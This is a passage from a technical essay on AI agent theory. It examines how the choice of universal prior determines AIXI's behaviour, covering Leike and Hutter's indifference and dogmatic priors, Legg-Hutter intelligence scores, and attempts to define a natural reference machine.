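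For an agent with an infinite lifetime, the conclusion is false for every computable policy. One example is the policy that always opens the left door. In some environment, the agent gets reward 0 and the same blank observation for as long as it follows this policy, and reward 1 at every step from its first departure on. This environment is computable, so a full-support prior gives it a positive weight $c$.

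Suppose the agent keeps opening the left door and receives only blanks and zeros. Under the prior, the probability that the first reward for persisting arrives after step $n$ is the tail of a convergent sum, so it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the expected value of persisting does too. The environment that rewards departure has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight is never below $c$, and departing is always worth at least $c$. Eventually, trying the right door has a higher expected value than persisting. The history of zeros up to that point has positive probability under the prior, so always opening the left door is not Bayes-optimal.

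The same construction works against any computable policy. Every such policy is undominated but suboptimal under every full-support prior over the class. Leike and Hutter reach this conclusion from the uncomputability of AIXI, which implies that no computable policy is optimal under any universal mixture. Such a policy is like Taylor's forecaster, who was optimal only if the prior excluded a possibility from the start. Demski restricted his post to finite sets and warned that the justification for Bayesianism is weaker when the sets are unbounded.

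This argument may do little to limit which behavior can be rationalized as Bayes-optimal. It shows that the agent eventually departs from its policy after a long enough run of zeros, but it sets no limit on how long the run must be, and discounting means that late departures barely affect the policy's value. The dogmatic prior relies on this. It has full support, yet it keeps an agent following a computable policy as long as the policy's expected future reward is not too low.

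### Rewards that come from the environment

These constructions are possible because the percept includes the reward, so a prior over environments is also a prior over what is rewarded. If a designer builds an agent to maximize reward but does not specify the prior, the agent could expect to be rewarded for solving problems or for standing still.

As long as the class contains hypotheses that connect any action with any observation, a known formula from observations to reward rules out no policy, unless the formula gives every observation the same reward. Suppose the reward is known to be the number of strawberries in a camera image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The buddy environment then needs only a small change. It fills the image with strawberries if the agent has taken $\pi(h')$ and otherwise leaves it empty, which is still a computable hypothesis.

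A fixed objective begins to exclude behaviour when part of the payoff depends on the action in the same way under every hypothesis. If opening a door costs 1.5 and the prize is 1, the person who opens it ends up with −0.5 at best. Staying outside yields 0, which is better in every world, so opening the door is not optimal under any prior over the prize's location.

### Trading probability for utility

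Since prior and utility affect a choice only through their product, one can stand in for the other. To make the trade, choose any positive number $c(\theta)$ for each world $\theta$ and set

$$w'(\theta)=\frac{w(\theta)\,c(\theta)}{C},\qquad U'(\theta,a)=\frac{U(\theta,a)}{c(\theta)},\qquad C=\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,c(\theta).$$

Then $\sum_\theta w(\theta)U(\theta,a)=C\sum_\theta w'(\theta)U'(\theta,a)$ for every action $a$. Since $C$ is the same for all actions, the agent with prior $w'$ and utility $U'$ ranks the actions in the same order as the original agent.

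Ann gave "left pays" a probability of 0.9 and valued the prize equally behind either door. A second woman might give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 but value a prize behind the right-hand door only one ninth as much as one behind the left. She also opens the left door. Like Ann, she switches after a second hint naming the right-hand door, because each hint multiplies both women's odds by the same factor. An observer who watches them open doors after any number of hints can't tell which woman started with unequal probabilities and which one values the prizes unequally.

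Fixing the utility function prevents such trades in a problem with known losses, but not when the environments set the rewards, because the prior can then adjust both the probability and the size of the reward. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action and has a weight of 0.05 adds as much to that action's expected value as one that gives a reward of 0.5 and has a weight of 0.1. The theorist can therefore raise the importance of an action without changing the stated objective, either by making its reward more probable or by moving weight to environments where the reward is larger.

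### What squared error excludes

The forecaster from the previous section is scored by squared error, and this loss function is the same under every hypothesis. Suppose he announces a probability of 1.2 that a coin will land heads. He loses $0.2^2=0.04$ if it does and $1.2^2=1.44$ if it doesn't. If he had announced 1, he would have lost 0 or 1, which is less in both cases. No prior makes 1.2 optimal, because its expected loss exceeds the minimum by $(1.2-h)^2$, where $h$ is the probability of heads, and this is at least 0.04 for every $h$ between 0 and 1. Splitting the worlds more finely doesn't change this, because the coin still lands heads or tails in each one, and the loss depends only on the forecast and how the coin lands.

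Squared error restricts sensible forecasts to the range from 0 to 1, but it doesn't restrict how they respond to evidence. Suppose a coin is tossed repeatedly, and the forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.1 after each head and 0.9 after each tail, no matter how many past tosses went against these forecasts. His forecasts are optimal under a prior that assigns each possible sequence the product of the probabilities he gave to its successive outcomes. These products form a consistent probability distribution over sequences, and its conditional probabilities are his forecasts. The same construction works for every rule whose forecasts stay between 0 and 1.

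Even a forecast of 1.2 can be excluded only because the forecaster knows how he will be scored. If the environment determined his reward instead, the hypothesis that it gives a reward of 1 for any number above 1 would rationalize that forecast as well.

### Sequences of actions that no information justifies

An agent that acts several times may learn something between actions, which gives an observer more ways to rationalize what it does. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) works out which sequences of actions still can't be rationalized. In its model, an analyst knows the agent's utility for every sequence of actions in every state of the world, but doesn't know the agent's prior or the information it received along the way. A sequence is rationalized if an optimizing agent would choose it with positive probability under some prior and some series of signals.

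In one example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, at a cost of 1 each. The project returns 4 if conditions are good and she has invested twice, and otherwise nothing. She invests in the first round but not the second, so she loses 1 whether or not conditions are good, while not investing at all would have given her 0. Her choice can be explained if she gave good conditions a probability of 0.5 and expected to learn the truth after the first round. Investing in the first round was then worth $0.5\times 2+0.5\times(-1)=0.5$, and she stopped because she learned that conditions were bad.

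In the other example, a firm can bet on technology X or Y. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one 3. The firm may also wait before betting, which multiplies its payoff by a factor $\delta$ below 1. No information justifies waiting if $\delta$ is below 4/5, because waiting pays at most $5\delta$, while tossing a fair coin between the two bets immediately gives an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right. If $\delta$ is at least 4/5, an even prior and the expectation of learning which technology is right before betting are enough to justify waiting. Comparing $5\delta$ only with the minimum payoff of 3 from an immediate bet would rule out waiting only for $\delta$ below 3/5, because it ignores the coin toss.

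De Oliveira and Lamba separate the two cases with what they call a deviation rule, a plan that replaces an agent's intended actions with others. The rule may depend on past actions but not on future ones, since the agent may not yet know what it will do later. "If you are about to wait, toss a coin and bet now" is a valid rule, and with $\delta$ below 4/5 it improves every sequence that begins with waiting. No such rule helps the executive, because any rule that stops her from investing and then pulling back must also stop her from making the first investment. She then loses the payoff of 2 from investing twice in good conditions.

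De Oliveira and Lamba's main theorem is that a sequence of actions is impossible to rationalize if and only if some deviation rule improves it in every state and makes no other sequence worse in any state. If there is such a rule, an agent that might choose the sequence can apply the rule to its whole strategy and gain in expectation, whatever its information, so its strategy was not optimal. For the converse, they use the finite number of states and actions to turn the search for a rule into a linear program. With a single period, the theorem reduces to a result closely related to the complete class theorem: an action is optimal under no prior if and only if some randomized action is strictly better in every state.

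The test is weak. In the investment example, all three possible sequences pass. De Oliveira and Lamba also show that sequences become harder to rule out as the agent becomes more risk-averse. Passing the test is also no sign that an agent reasons as a Bayesian. In a note they credit to Andrew Caplin, they point out that an agent whose beliefs violate Bayesian updating could produce the same set of sequences, provided its beliefs rule out the same states.

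Data on many agents narrow down which behavior can be rational. If a large number of executives face the same problem with independent information, at most two thirds of them can rationally invest and then pull back. Each who does so loses 1, and each who invests twice gains at most 2, so if more than two thirds pulled back, the average payoff would be below the 0 they could all have had by not investing. This limit depends on the independence of their information, because if they all received the same encouraging signal followed by the same discouraging one, all of them might pull back.

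All these results assume that the information doesn't depend on the agent's actions. De Oliveira and Lamba report that Makris and Renou have since adapted the main theorem to cases where it does, such as when an executive invests in the first round partly to find out whether the project is good.

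## Universal priors that make AIXI follow any computable policy

A universal prior must give every environment in Hutter's class some weight, but it may still give most of the weight to one of them. Take any universal mixture $\xi$ and any environment $\rho$ in the class. For rational weights $q>0$ and $q'\ge 0$ with $q+q'\le 1$, the combination

$$\xi'=q\,\xi+q'\rho$$

is again a universal mixture, since every environment keeps at least a fraction $q$ of its former weight. With $q=0.01$ and $q'=0.99$, an agent begins at least 99 percent sure of $\rho$, yet it has excluded nothing.

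Leike and Hutter construct two bad universal priors for AIXI. The indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy for as long as it expects that policy to yield some minimum reward.

### The indifference prior

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter define a reference machine $U'$ that reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key, $s_1 s_2\dots s_m$. The rest of the program, $p$, runs on an ordinary universal machine $U$. Wherever the key has a 1, $U'$ swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it on:

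$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t})=U(p,\;a_{1:t}\oplus s_{1:t}),$$

where $\oplus$ stands for the swapping. After step $m$, the actions go through unchanged.

The universal mixture for $U'$ feeds the machine with coin tosses, so all $2^m$ keys are equally probable. Whatever the agent does at a given step, $U$ receives each action with probability 1/2. The probability of a series of percepts is therefore an average over all action sequences $b$ of length $m$:

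$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=2^{-m}\sum_{b}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,b).$$

The agent's own actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so every policy has the same expected reward. All policies are therefore Bayes-optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

Observing earlier swaps doesn't help the agent predict later ones. If it chooses the left door and sees the right door open, it can conclude that the machine swapped its first action, but it still can't predict whether the machine will swap the second, because the second bit of the key comes from a separate coin toss. The one-time pad in cryptography hides a message in the same way, by combining it with a random key of equal length.

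The indifference prior rules out no environment, whereas an agent that is certain of being in heaven is also indifferent between all policies but has ruled out every other environment. Any program for $U$ also runs on $U'$ when preceded by a key of $m$ zeros, which leaves the actions unchanged. So for $m=10$, an environment in which the agent's controls work normally keeps at least 1/1,024 of its original weight. If there are more than two actions, one can number them and have the key shift the numbers cyclically.

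The construction depends on the agent's lifetime ending by step $m$. After that step, the agent's actions affect what happens, and the proof no longer applies. Leike and Hutter regard $U'$ as an unnatural machine because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. They note that prediction has a similar weakness, since the bound on a predictor's errors guarantees nothing about the first $m$ guesses if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits.

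### The dogmatic prior

Let $\pi$ be any deterministic computable policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. To prove their Theorem 7, Leike and Hutter construct another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action after every history $h$ that agrees with $\pi$ and has $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$.

1. Define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ as long as the agent obeys $\pi$. At the agent's first departure, and at every step after it, $\nu$ sends a blank observation and a reward of 0.
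2. This environment belongs to Hutter's class. A program can approximate the probabilities in $\xi$ from below, and it can check for obedience by running $\pi$.
3. Let $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. This is a universal mixture, because $\xi$ keeps a positive share. The two shares add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.
4. Suppose the agent has obeyed $\pi$ throughout $h$. Then $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the percepts in $h$ exactly the same probability, and Bayes's rule leaves the odds between them at $1$ to $\varepsilon$. The posterior weights are $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$, however long the history is.
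5. If the agent goes on obeying, it expects the same reward from both components, so
$$V_{\xi'}^\pi(h)=\tfrac{1}{1+\varepsilon}V_\xi^\pi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}V_\xi^\pi(h)=V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon.$$
6. If it departs, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$. Departing is therefore worth at most
$$\tfrac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

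With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent gives $\nu$ a probability of about 0.9901 and $\xi$ about 0.0099. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.0099, so the agent follows $\pi$ as long as doing so is worth more than 0.01. Suppose that under $\xi$ the policy is worth 0.02 and the best departure 0.95. An agent with the original prior would depart at once. Under the dogmatic prior, the departure is worth only $0.0099\times 0.95$, or about 0.0094, so the agent keeps following $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to $\pi$ as if to an ideology.

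The agent still learns while it obeys. In Leike's later version of the proof, each environment has a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent obeys but sends it to hell if it deviates. While the agent obeys, percepts that count against an environment count equally against its twin. The agent can therefore learn which pair describes its world, but it would have to deviate to learn which member of the pair does. If it deviated and then received any reward, it would know that $\nu$ was false.

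Full support doesn't prevent any of this. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, every environment keeps at least 1/200 of the weight it had under $\xi$. Reducing the weights of a sequence predictor's hypotheses by the same factor would raise the bound on its errors by at most eight. The obedient agent, however, never sees what would have followed another action. Unlike Ann when she gave "right pays" a probability of zero, it could still change its mind after a single reward for departing, but its prior gives it a reason never to depart.

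### Limits of the theorem

The theorem requires $\pi$ to be computable so that $\nu$ can detect departures from it. The policy must also be deterministic. If $\pi$ sometimes opened the left door and sometimes the right, neither choice would count as a departure, so $\nu$ would not penalize either one.

The threshold $\varepsilon$ applies to the reward that the agent expects from obedience, given what it has seen. A simpler prior than the universal mixture can illustrate how many failures the agent will tolerate. Suppose each of two doors gives a reward of 1 with some fixed, unknown frequency, and all frequencies from 0 to 1 are equally probable beforehand. After $n$ failures in a row at the left door, the expected reward from staying there is $1/(n+2)$. An agent with only this prior would switch after the first failure, when the expected reward is 1/3 at the left door and 1/2 at the untried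 right door. If the prior also includes an environment that copies these doors but punishes any departure from the left one, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ as before, the agent will tolerate at least 98 failures in a row. If it receives a single reward along the way, it will stay for at least 198 trials. With $\varepsilon$ at one millionth, it will tolerate almost a million straight failures.

If the policy does bring in reward, obedience can last forever. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic and has weight $w$ in $\xi$. Since it predicts every percept correctly, its posterior weight within $\xi$ never falls below $w$, and so

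$$V_\xi^\pi(h)\ge w\,V_\mu^\pi(h)$$

after every obedient history. If the policy's true value always stays above some number $c$, any $\varepsilon$ below $wc$ keeps the agent obedient for good. For example, if $\mu$ has a weight of one in a million and the policy is always worth at least 0.29, one ten-millionth is small enough.

### Emulating a policy in every environment

Making the agent follow $\pi$ for a limited number of steps largely determines how much reward it gets. Two policies that choose the same actions for the first $k$ steps differ in value by at most the discount weight of the later steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, the steps after the 44th carry less than 1 percent of the total weight, so a prior that makes the agent follow $\pi$ for 44 steps gives it a value within 0.01 of that of $\pi$ in any environment.

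To find such a prior, the theorist lists every history that an agent obeying $\pi$ could have at any of those 44 steps. With two possible percepts, there are about 18 trillion such histories. After each one, $\xi$ still assigns positive weight to some environment that gives reward from then on, so the expected value of obeying is positive. Because the list is finite, there is a smallest such value, and the theorist sets $\varepsilon$ below it. Even an agent that has received nothing but zeros will then obey $\pi$ for all 44 steps.

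Leike and Hutter prove this in general as Corollary 8. For every computable policy $\pi$ and every margin $\delta>0$, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI's value differs from that of $\pi$ by less than $\delta$ in every environment, including uncomputable ones. AIXI can also be made to approximate an uncomputable policy, because a program can store the policy's first $k$ actions for every possible history in a table and do anything afterwards. A dogmatic prior for the tabulated policy then gives AIXI nearly the same value as the original.

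When the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, the table covers every action that can affect its reward. Corollary 9 states that for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal mixture under which the policy's actions are the only optimal ones during those $m$ steps. After that, no reward remains and all actions tie. The corollary uses a different prior for each policy, whereas the indifference prior makes all policies optimal at once.

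### Every third bit, bandits and loops

Suppose the agent must predict a computable sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. Leike and Hutter consider a policy that gets only every third bit right. It earns 1/3 per step on average, less than the 1/2 an agent would earn by tossing a fair coin. With $\gamma=0.9$, the policy's true value varies between about 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct guess is due. Because this value never comes near zero, a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps AIXI following the policy forever.

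AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so after enough steps the agent is nearly certain that two of its next three guesses will be wrong. It makes them anyway because it calculates that a correct guess at the wrong time would probably forfeit all future reward.

A bandit problem is a choice between several arms, like a row of slot machines, each of which pays out with its own fixed probabilities. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward. In the earlier two-door example, which is a bandit problem, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ stayed with a left door that always gave 0.5, but a more patient agent would have tried the right door. Under a dogmatic prior for the left door with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the more patient agent stays with the left door too. Hell lasts forever, so trying the right door is worth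 at most 0.0099 for any discount factor.

A dogmatic prior can keep an agent in a loop in the same way. For example, a robot might circle through four rooms and collect a reward of 0.2 in one of them, while a fifth room, off the circuit, would give a reward of 1 at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, circling has a value of at least 0.042 from any point on the loop. Once the robot has learned the circuit's rewards, a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ is enough to keep it out of the fifth room.

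The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. Leike notes that if discounting keeps the agent's horizon bounded, a similar prior can trap a Bayesian agent even when all its hypotheses are ergodic Markov decision processes, in which it can always return to any state. To an agent with $\gamma=0.9$, a hundred steps without reward are nearly as bad as hell, because later rewards carry less than 0.00003 of the total weight. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a departure from the policy that leads to a hundred steps without reward is still worth less than 0.01.

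### An agent with a horizon of one step

An agent that maximizes only the current step's reward can still learn to predict under a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter explain that this agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", but that is not quite the whole reason, because $\nu$ also gives no reward for the step on which the agent departs from $\pi$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this makes a correct guess that departs from $\pi$ look about a hundred times less valuable than it is. But on the bits that $\pi$ gets wrong, following $\pi$ soon looks even less valuable, because the agent learns that $\pi$'s guess will earn nothing and gives no weight to the later rewards that would have made following it worthwhile. Even a tiny chance of reward for the other guess is then enough to make the agent choose it.

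The agent can make only a limited number of errors, because each one removes at least a fixed amount of probability, as Hutter showed in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI. Let $w'$ be the prior weight of the true environment. When the agent guesses wrong, the environments that would reward its guess must have a combined weight of at least $w'$, since the true environment would reward the other guess and the agent still preferred this one. When the reward doesn't come, all of those environments are ruled out. The total weight was at most 1 to begin with, so the agent makes fewer than $1/w'$ errors.

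This also applies to the dogmatic prior. If the true environment has a weight of 1/1,000 under $\xi$, it has a weight of at least 1/200,000 under $\xi'$ with $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the agent makes fewer than 200,000 errors. An ordinary sequence predictor that gave the true environment the same weight would make at most 17, because each error removes half of the remaining probability. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter conjectures that the agent's true limit is closer to the predictor's, but he couldn't prove it.

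Such a short horizon does not solve the problem in general. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes an agent that must find the lower of two numbers. At each step it enters 0 or 1, and a fixed function maps that input to a value from 1 to 4, with all 16 possible functions equally probable. If the agent first enters 0 and gets a 2, the expected value of entering 1 is still 2.5. An agent that considers only the next result therefore enters 0 forever, even though there is a one in four chance that entering 1 would return a 1 every time. An agent minimizing the total would try 1 if it had more than three turns left.

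### Legg-Hutter intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In Leike and Hutter's version, the score of a policy is its value in every environment, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi,$$

with all values taken at the start, before any history. The score lies strictly between 0 and 1, since heaven and hell both have positive weight and the agent can't influence its reward in either. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. The lowest belongs to what Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, an agent that minimizes expected reward.

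Hutter introduced balanced Pareto optimality because ordinary Pareto optimality seemed too weak. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal if switching to another policy never brings gains in some environments that outweigh the losses in others, with environments weighted by the prior. Leike shows that this is equivalent to having the highest Legg-Hutter score, and so to being Bayes-optimal. Unlike ordinary Pareto optimality, the balanced version excludes some policies, but which ones it excludes depends on the prior.

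AIXI's score depends so much on its prior that it can do very badly on a measure that uses a different one. The policy that scores lowest on a measure based on $\xi$ is not computable, but a program can store its first $k$ actions in a table, and for large $k$ the tabulated policy scores almost as badly. By Corollary 8, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for the tabulated policy gets almost the same score as that policy. Leike and Hutter conclude in Corollary 13 that, for any measure of this kind, some version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. This AIXI maximizes expected reward under its own full-support prior, yet by the original measure it does hardly better than an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible.

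One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, as in Corollary 14. If AIXI's first action is to open the left door, we can define an environment where that action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, and give this environment 99 percent of the weight in a new universal mixture. AIXI then scores at most 0.01 on the new measure, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

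The choice of prior can also favor other policies, not just lower AIXI's score. By Corollary 15, for every computable policy and every margin, there is a measure on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter give "do nothing" as an example. Such a score may still be low, because the maximum itself may be low under a dogmatic prior. To give doing nothing a high score, a theorist can put 99 percent of the prior's weight on an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent first moves and 0 forever after. Doing nothing then scores at least 0.99.

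Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", a claim that Leike says these results seriously challenge. More recent work states the claim more carefully. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This is correct and compatible with all three corollaries, which depend on the choice of that prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise lists the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour.

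*From AGI to ASI* adds that the universal prior is not arbitrary, since it follows from first principles that favour simple environments. But those principles do not determine the reference machine. A dogmatic prior can favour short programs just as consistently if its reference machine applies the hell rule to every program that doesn't start with a special code.

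## How much information a bad universal prior must contain

An obvious objection to the dogmatic prior is that nobody would arrive at it by accident, because someone has to pick a bad policy and then build a reference machine around it. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural. But a machine can be odd either because it contains a lot of arbitrary data or because it contains one short rule that we dislike, and program length distinguishes the two cases.

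### The length of a dogmatic machine

Let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine and $\pi$ the policy of always opening the left door. A dogmatic machine $U'$ can start by counting the zeros at the beginning of a program. If it reads twenty zeros, it runs the rest of the program on $U$. If it reads a 1 before then, it runs the rest on $U$ with the hell rule added, so that all reward stops once the agent departs from $\pi$. A program chosen by coin tosses begins with twenty zeros with probability $2^{-20}$, so the ordinary environments keep a share $\varepsilon=2^{-20}$ of the weight, and copies with the hell rule get the rest.

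To imitate $U'$, the ordinary machine needs a description of $U$, the policy and the number 20. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for both of their constructions, in both directions:

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |

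Here $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy, the threshold or the lifetime, and $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself. The bound includes $K(U)$ for any modification of $U$, harmless or not, and the dogma adds only $K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$.

In the example, both terms are small. "Always open the left door" ignores its input and returns one symbol, so suppose it takes 10 bits. The threshold takes 9 more, because it depends only on the number 20, which can be written as the binary numeral 10100 with four zeros in front to mark its length. The total is 19 bits, less than three typed characters take up. In the other direction, the added length is the twenty opening zeros.

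Twenty bits do little harm to a predictor, since they raise the limit on its errors by at most twenty. But an agent with this prior stays with the left door as long as it expects more than about a millionth of the maximum reward.

A limit on information excludes most policies. With two actions and two percepts, a policy for ten steps must specify an action for each of 1,023 histories, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of at most 100 bits, so a theorist who can use only 100 bits to describe $\pi$ can write almost none of these policies into a prior. Most of them are random tables with no description much shorter than the table. But the limit still allows simple bad policies, such as doing nothing, always going left or getting every third bit right, because their programs are very short. A competent policy may well need a longer program.

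### Punishments that offset each other

A defender of AIXI can reply that an ordinary prior also contains a version of the hell rule for every computable policy. Some environments punish the agent for leaving the left door, and others punish it for staying. If their weights are about equal, the agent can disregard them and act on the rest of its evidence. On this account, the dogmatic prior causes trouble only because it gives one policy's hell rule more weight than the others.

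To see how equal the weights must be, suppose that apart from such punishments the left door is worth 0.5 and the right door 0.6. Let $t$ be the probability that opening the right door leads to hell and $s$ the probability that opening the left one does. The agent opens the right door if

$$0.6\,(1-t)>0.5\,(1-s).$$

If $t=s$, it always does. If $s=0$, it does only when $t$ is below 1/6. If the right door were worth 0.501 instead, $t$ would have to be below about 1/500.

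So the defender doesn't need exact balance, but he does need to prove that, for every history the agent is likely to reach and every pair of actions, the punishing environments change the comparison between the actions by less than the gap in expected reward from all other environments. The invariance theorem isn't enough to prove this, because it fixes weights only up to a constant factor, and a constant of ten bits lets $t$ be 1,024 times $s$. The claim is also false for the dogmatic machine, which is universal, so a proof would have to assume some property that ordinary machines have and dogmatic ones lack.

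Balance at the start would not be enough either, because the agent can upset it by opening the same door each time. Suppose it has opened the left door a thousand times without harm. This rules out the hypothesis that the left door is always fatal, but not the hypothesis that the right door is. A deterministic hypothesis that still punishes opening the left door must specify a later step for the punishment, such as step 1,001. For most numbers of that size, this takes about ten more bits, which divides the hypothesis's weight by about a thousand.

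The surviving punishment might still be too improbable to matter. If the hell rule takes 30 bits to write on an ordinary machine, an environment with the rule has about a billionth the weight of the same environment without it. But there is another such rule for every computable policy that agrees with the agent's history, and the proof would have to bound their total weight.

### The search for a natural machine

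In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller proposes one possible answer for the missing property, which is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He takes a string $s$ of a million coin tosses, to which a simple machine gives a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then alters the machine so that the one-bit program 0 prints $s$, and putting a 1 in front of any original program runs it as before. The altered machine is still universal, and it gives $s$ a probability above 1/2. It can imitate the simple machine by adding one bit to each program, but the simple machine needs the whole of $s$ to imitate the altered machine.

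To turn this into numbers, Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. A machine that has already read a bit behaves like a new machine, so each bit moves the process from one machine to another. Müller allows only moves that lead to universal machines. If the process had a stationary distribution, it would spend a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, and those shares could serve as weights that don't depend on any particular machine.

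No such distribution exists. Müller constructs a sequence of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the sequence is therefore universal, yet the process moves from $M_i$ to the next one with probability $1-2^{-i}$. The chance that it goes on like this forever is

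$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

The process can reach $M_1$ from any universal machine and then has at least this chance of never returning, so the long-run share of time it spends at each machine is zero. Müller likens the sequence to a computer virus.

Müller also has a more general argument, which applies a computable renaming of the output strings to every machine. The process moves among the renamed machines exactly as it did among the originals, so a stationary distribution would have to give a machine and its renamed copy equal probabilities. There are infinitely many copies, and equal positive probabilities for all of them can't add up to 1. Some smaller families of machines do have a stationary distribution, such as one in which a fixed string of bits resets every machine to the same universal one. But renaming turns each of these families into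 another that is equally natural, and he concludes that every attempt to remove machine dependence will fail for this reason. The outputs of an agent's environment include its rewards, so a renaming that exchanges 0 and 1 turns heaven, where every reward is 1, into hell, where every reward is 0.

Even without this obstacle, difficulty of imitation would be a poor test for dogma. It would catch a machine with a million bits of arbitrary data but miss the always-left machine, which adds only 19 bits. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the test can even favour the dogmatic machine, because the ordinary machine becomes the harder one to imitate. Running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes a million opening zeros, while writing the number one million takes only 39 bits in the code used above.

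Requiring short compilers in both directions deals with that case. A limit of 100 bits keeps $\varepsilon$ from falling below $2^{-100}$ and excludes the indifference machine in the table for any lifetime above 100 steps, but it doesn't exclude the always-left machine with its twenty zeros. Keeping $\varepsilon$ above 1/10 would require a limit of three bits, whereas an interpreter for one common programming language written in another takes thousands. Leike and Hutter raise the more basic objection that compilers have to be measured against some reference machine. The requirement therefore only moves the choice to that machine, and the dogmatic machine passes if it is the reference.

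Averaging over all machines still requires choosing how to weight them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines a predictor with a prior over machines (a "hyperprior") as well as over what they compute. If the hyperprior includes every universal machine, the resulting class of priors is the same as without it. A theorist can put 99 percent of the weight on a dogmatic machine, and the average will still be a universal mixture. The paper infers that if some class of machines is especially good for induction, it can't allow arbitrary weights.

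Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, would remove the interpreting machine. He treats the agent as part of its environment, with the universe as the only machine, and replaces simplicity with "weakness", the number of tasks a set of rules can complete. That number depends on which declarative programs are used to describe tasks, so the measure is objective, as he claims, only if physics singles out one set of programs.

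### Symmetric priors

Another way to restrict the prior is to require symmetry. Leike and Hutter mention a "symmetric" universal prior from Legg and Veness, chosen so that an agent acting at random has a Legg-Hutter score of exactly 1/2. One way to get this result is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. If neither environment ever stops, a policy that ignores its percepts has some value $V$ in one and $1-V$ in the other, so its average value is 1/2. The policy "do nothing" ignores its percepts, so no symmetric measure of this sort can give it a score of 0.99.

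Symmetry also weakens the simplest dogmatic prior. Heaven is the mirror image of hell, so departing from $\pi$ is equally likely to lead to either and is worth about 0.5. The agent now follows $\pi$ only if it expects doing so to be worth at least about 0.5.

A small change to the construction undoes this. The dogmatic environment now copies a symmetric universal mixture only where the first reward is 1, produces nothing otherwise, and punishes departures from $\pi$ from the second step on. Its mirror image therefore allows only a first reward of 0. The two environments have equal weights and the whole prior is symmetric, but a first reward of 1 breaks the symmetry by ruling out the mirror image, and with it the chance of heaven. From then on, departing from $\pi$ is worth less than $2\varepsilon$, or under two millionths in the running example.

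### An environment chosen after the prior

Suppose everyone nevertheless agreed on a natural machine and on a rule for breaking ties. AIXI would then have a definite first action, say opening the left door. An adversary could put it in the environment from Corollary 14, in which that action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. AIXI would get no reward there, while an agent that opens the right door first would get the maximum reward.

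The environment's description is as short as the dogma's, since it needs only one action and a fixed rule. The adversary doesn't have to compute what AIXI will do, because with two doors there are two candidate environments, one for each door that could be fatal, and AIXI fails in one of them under any prior.

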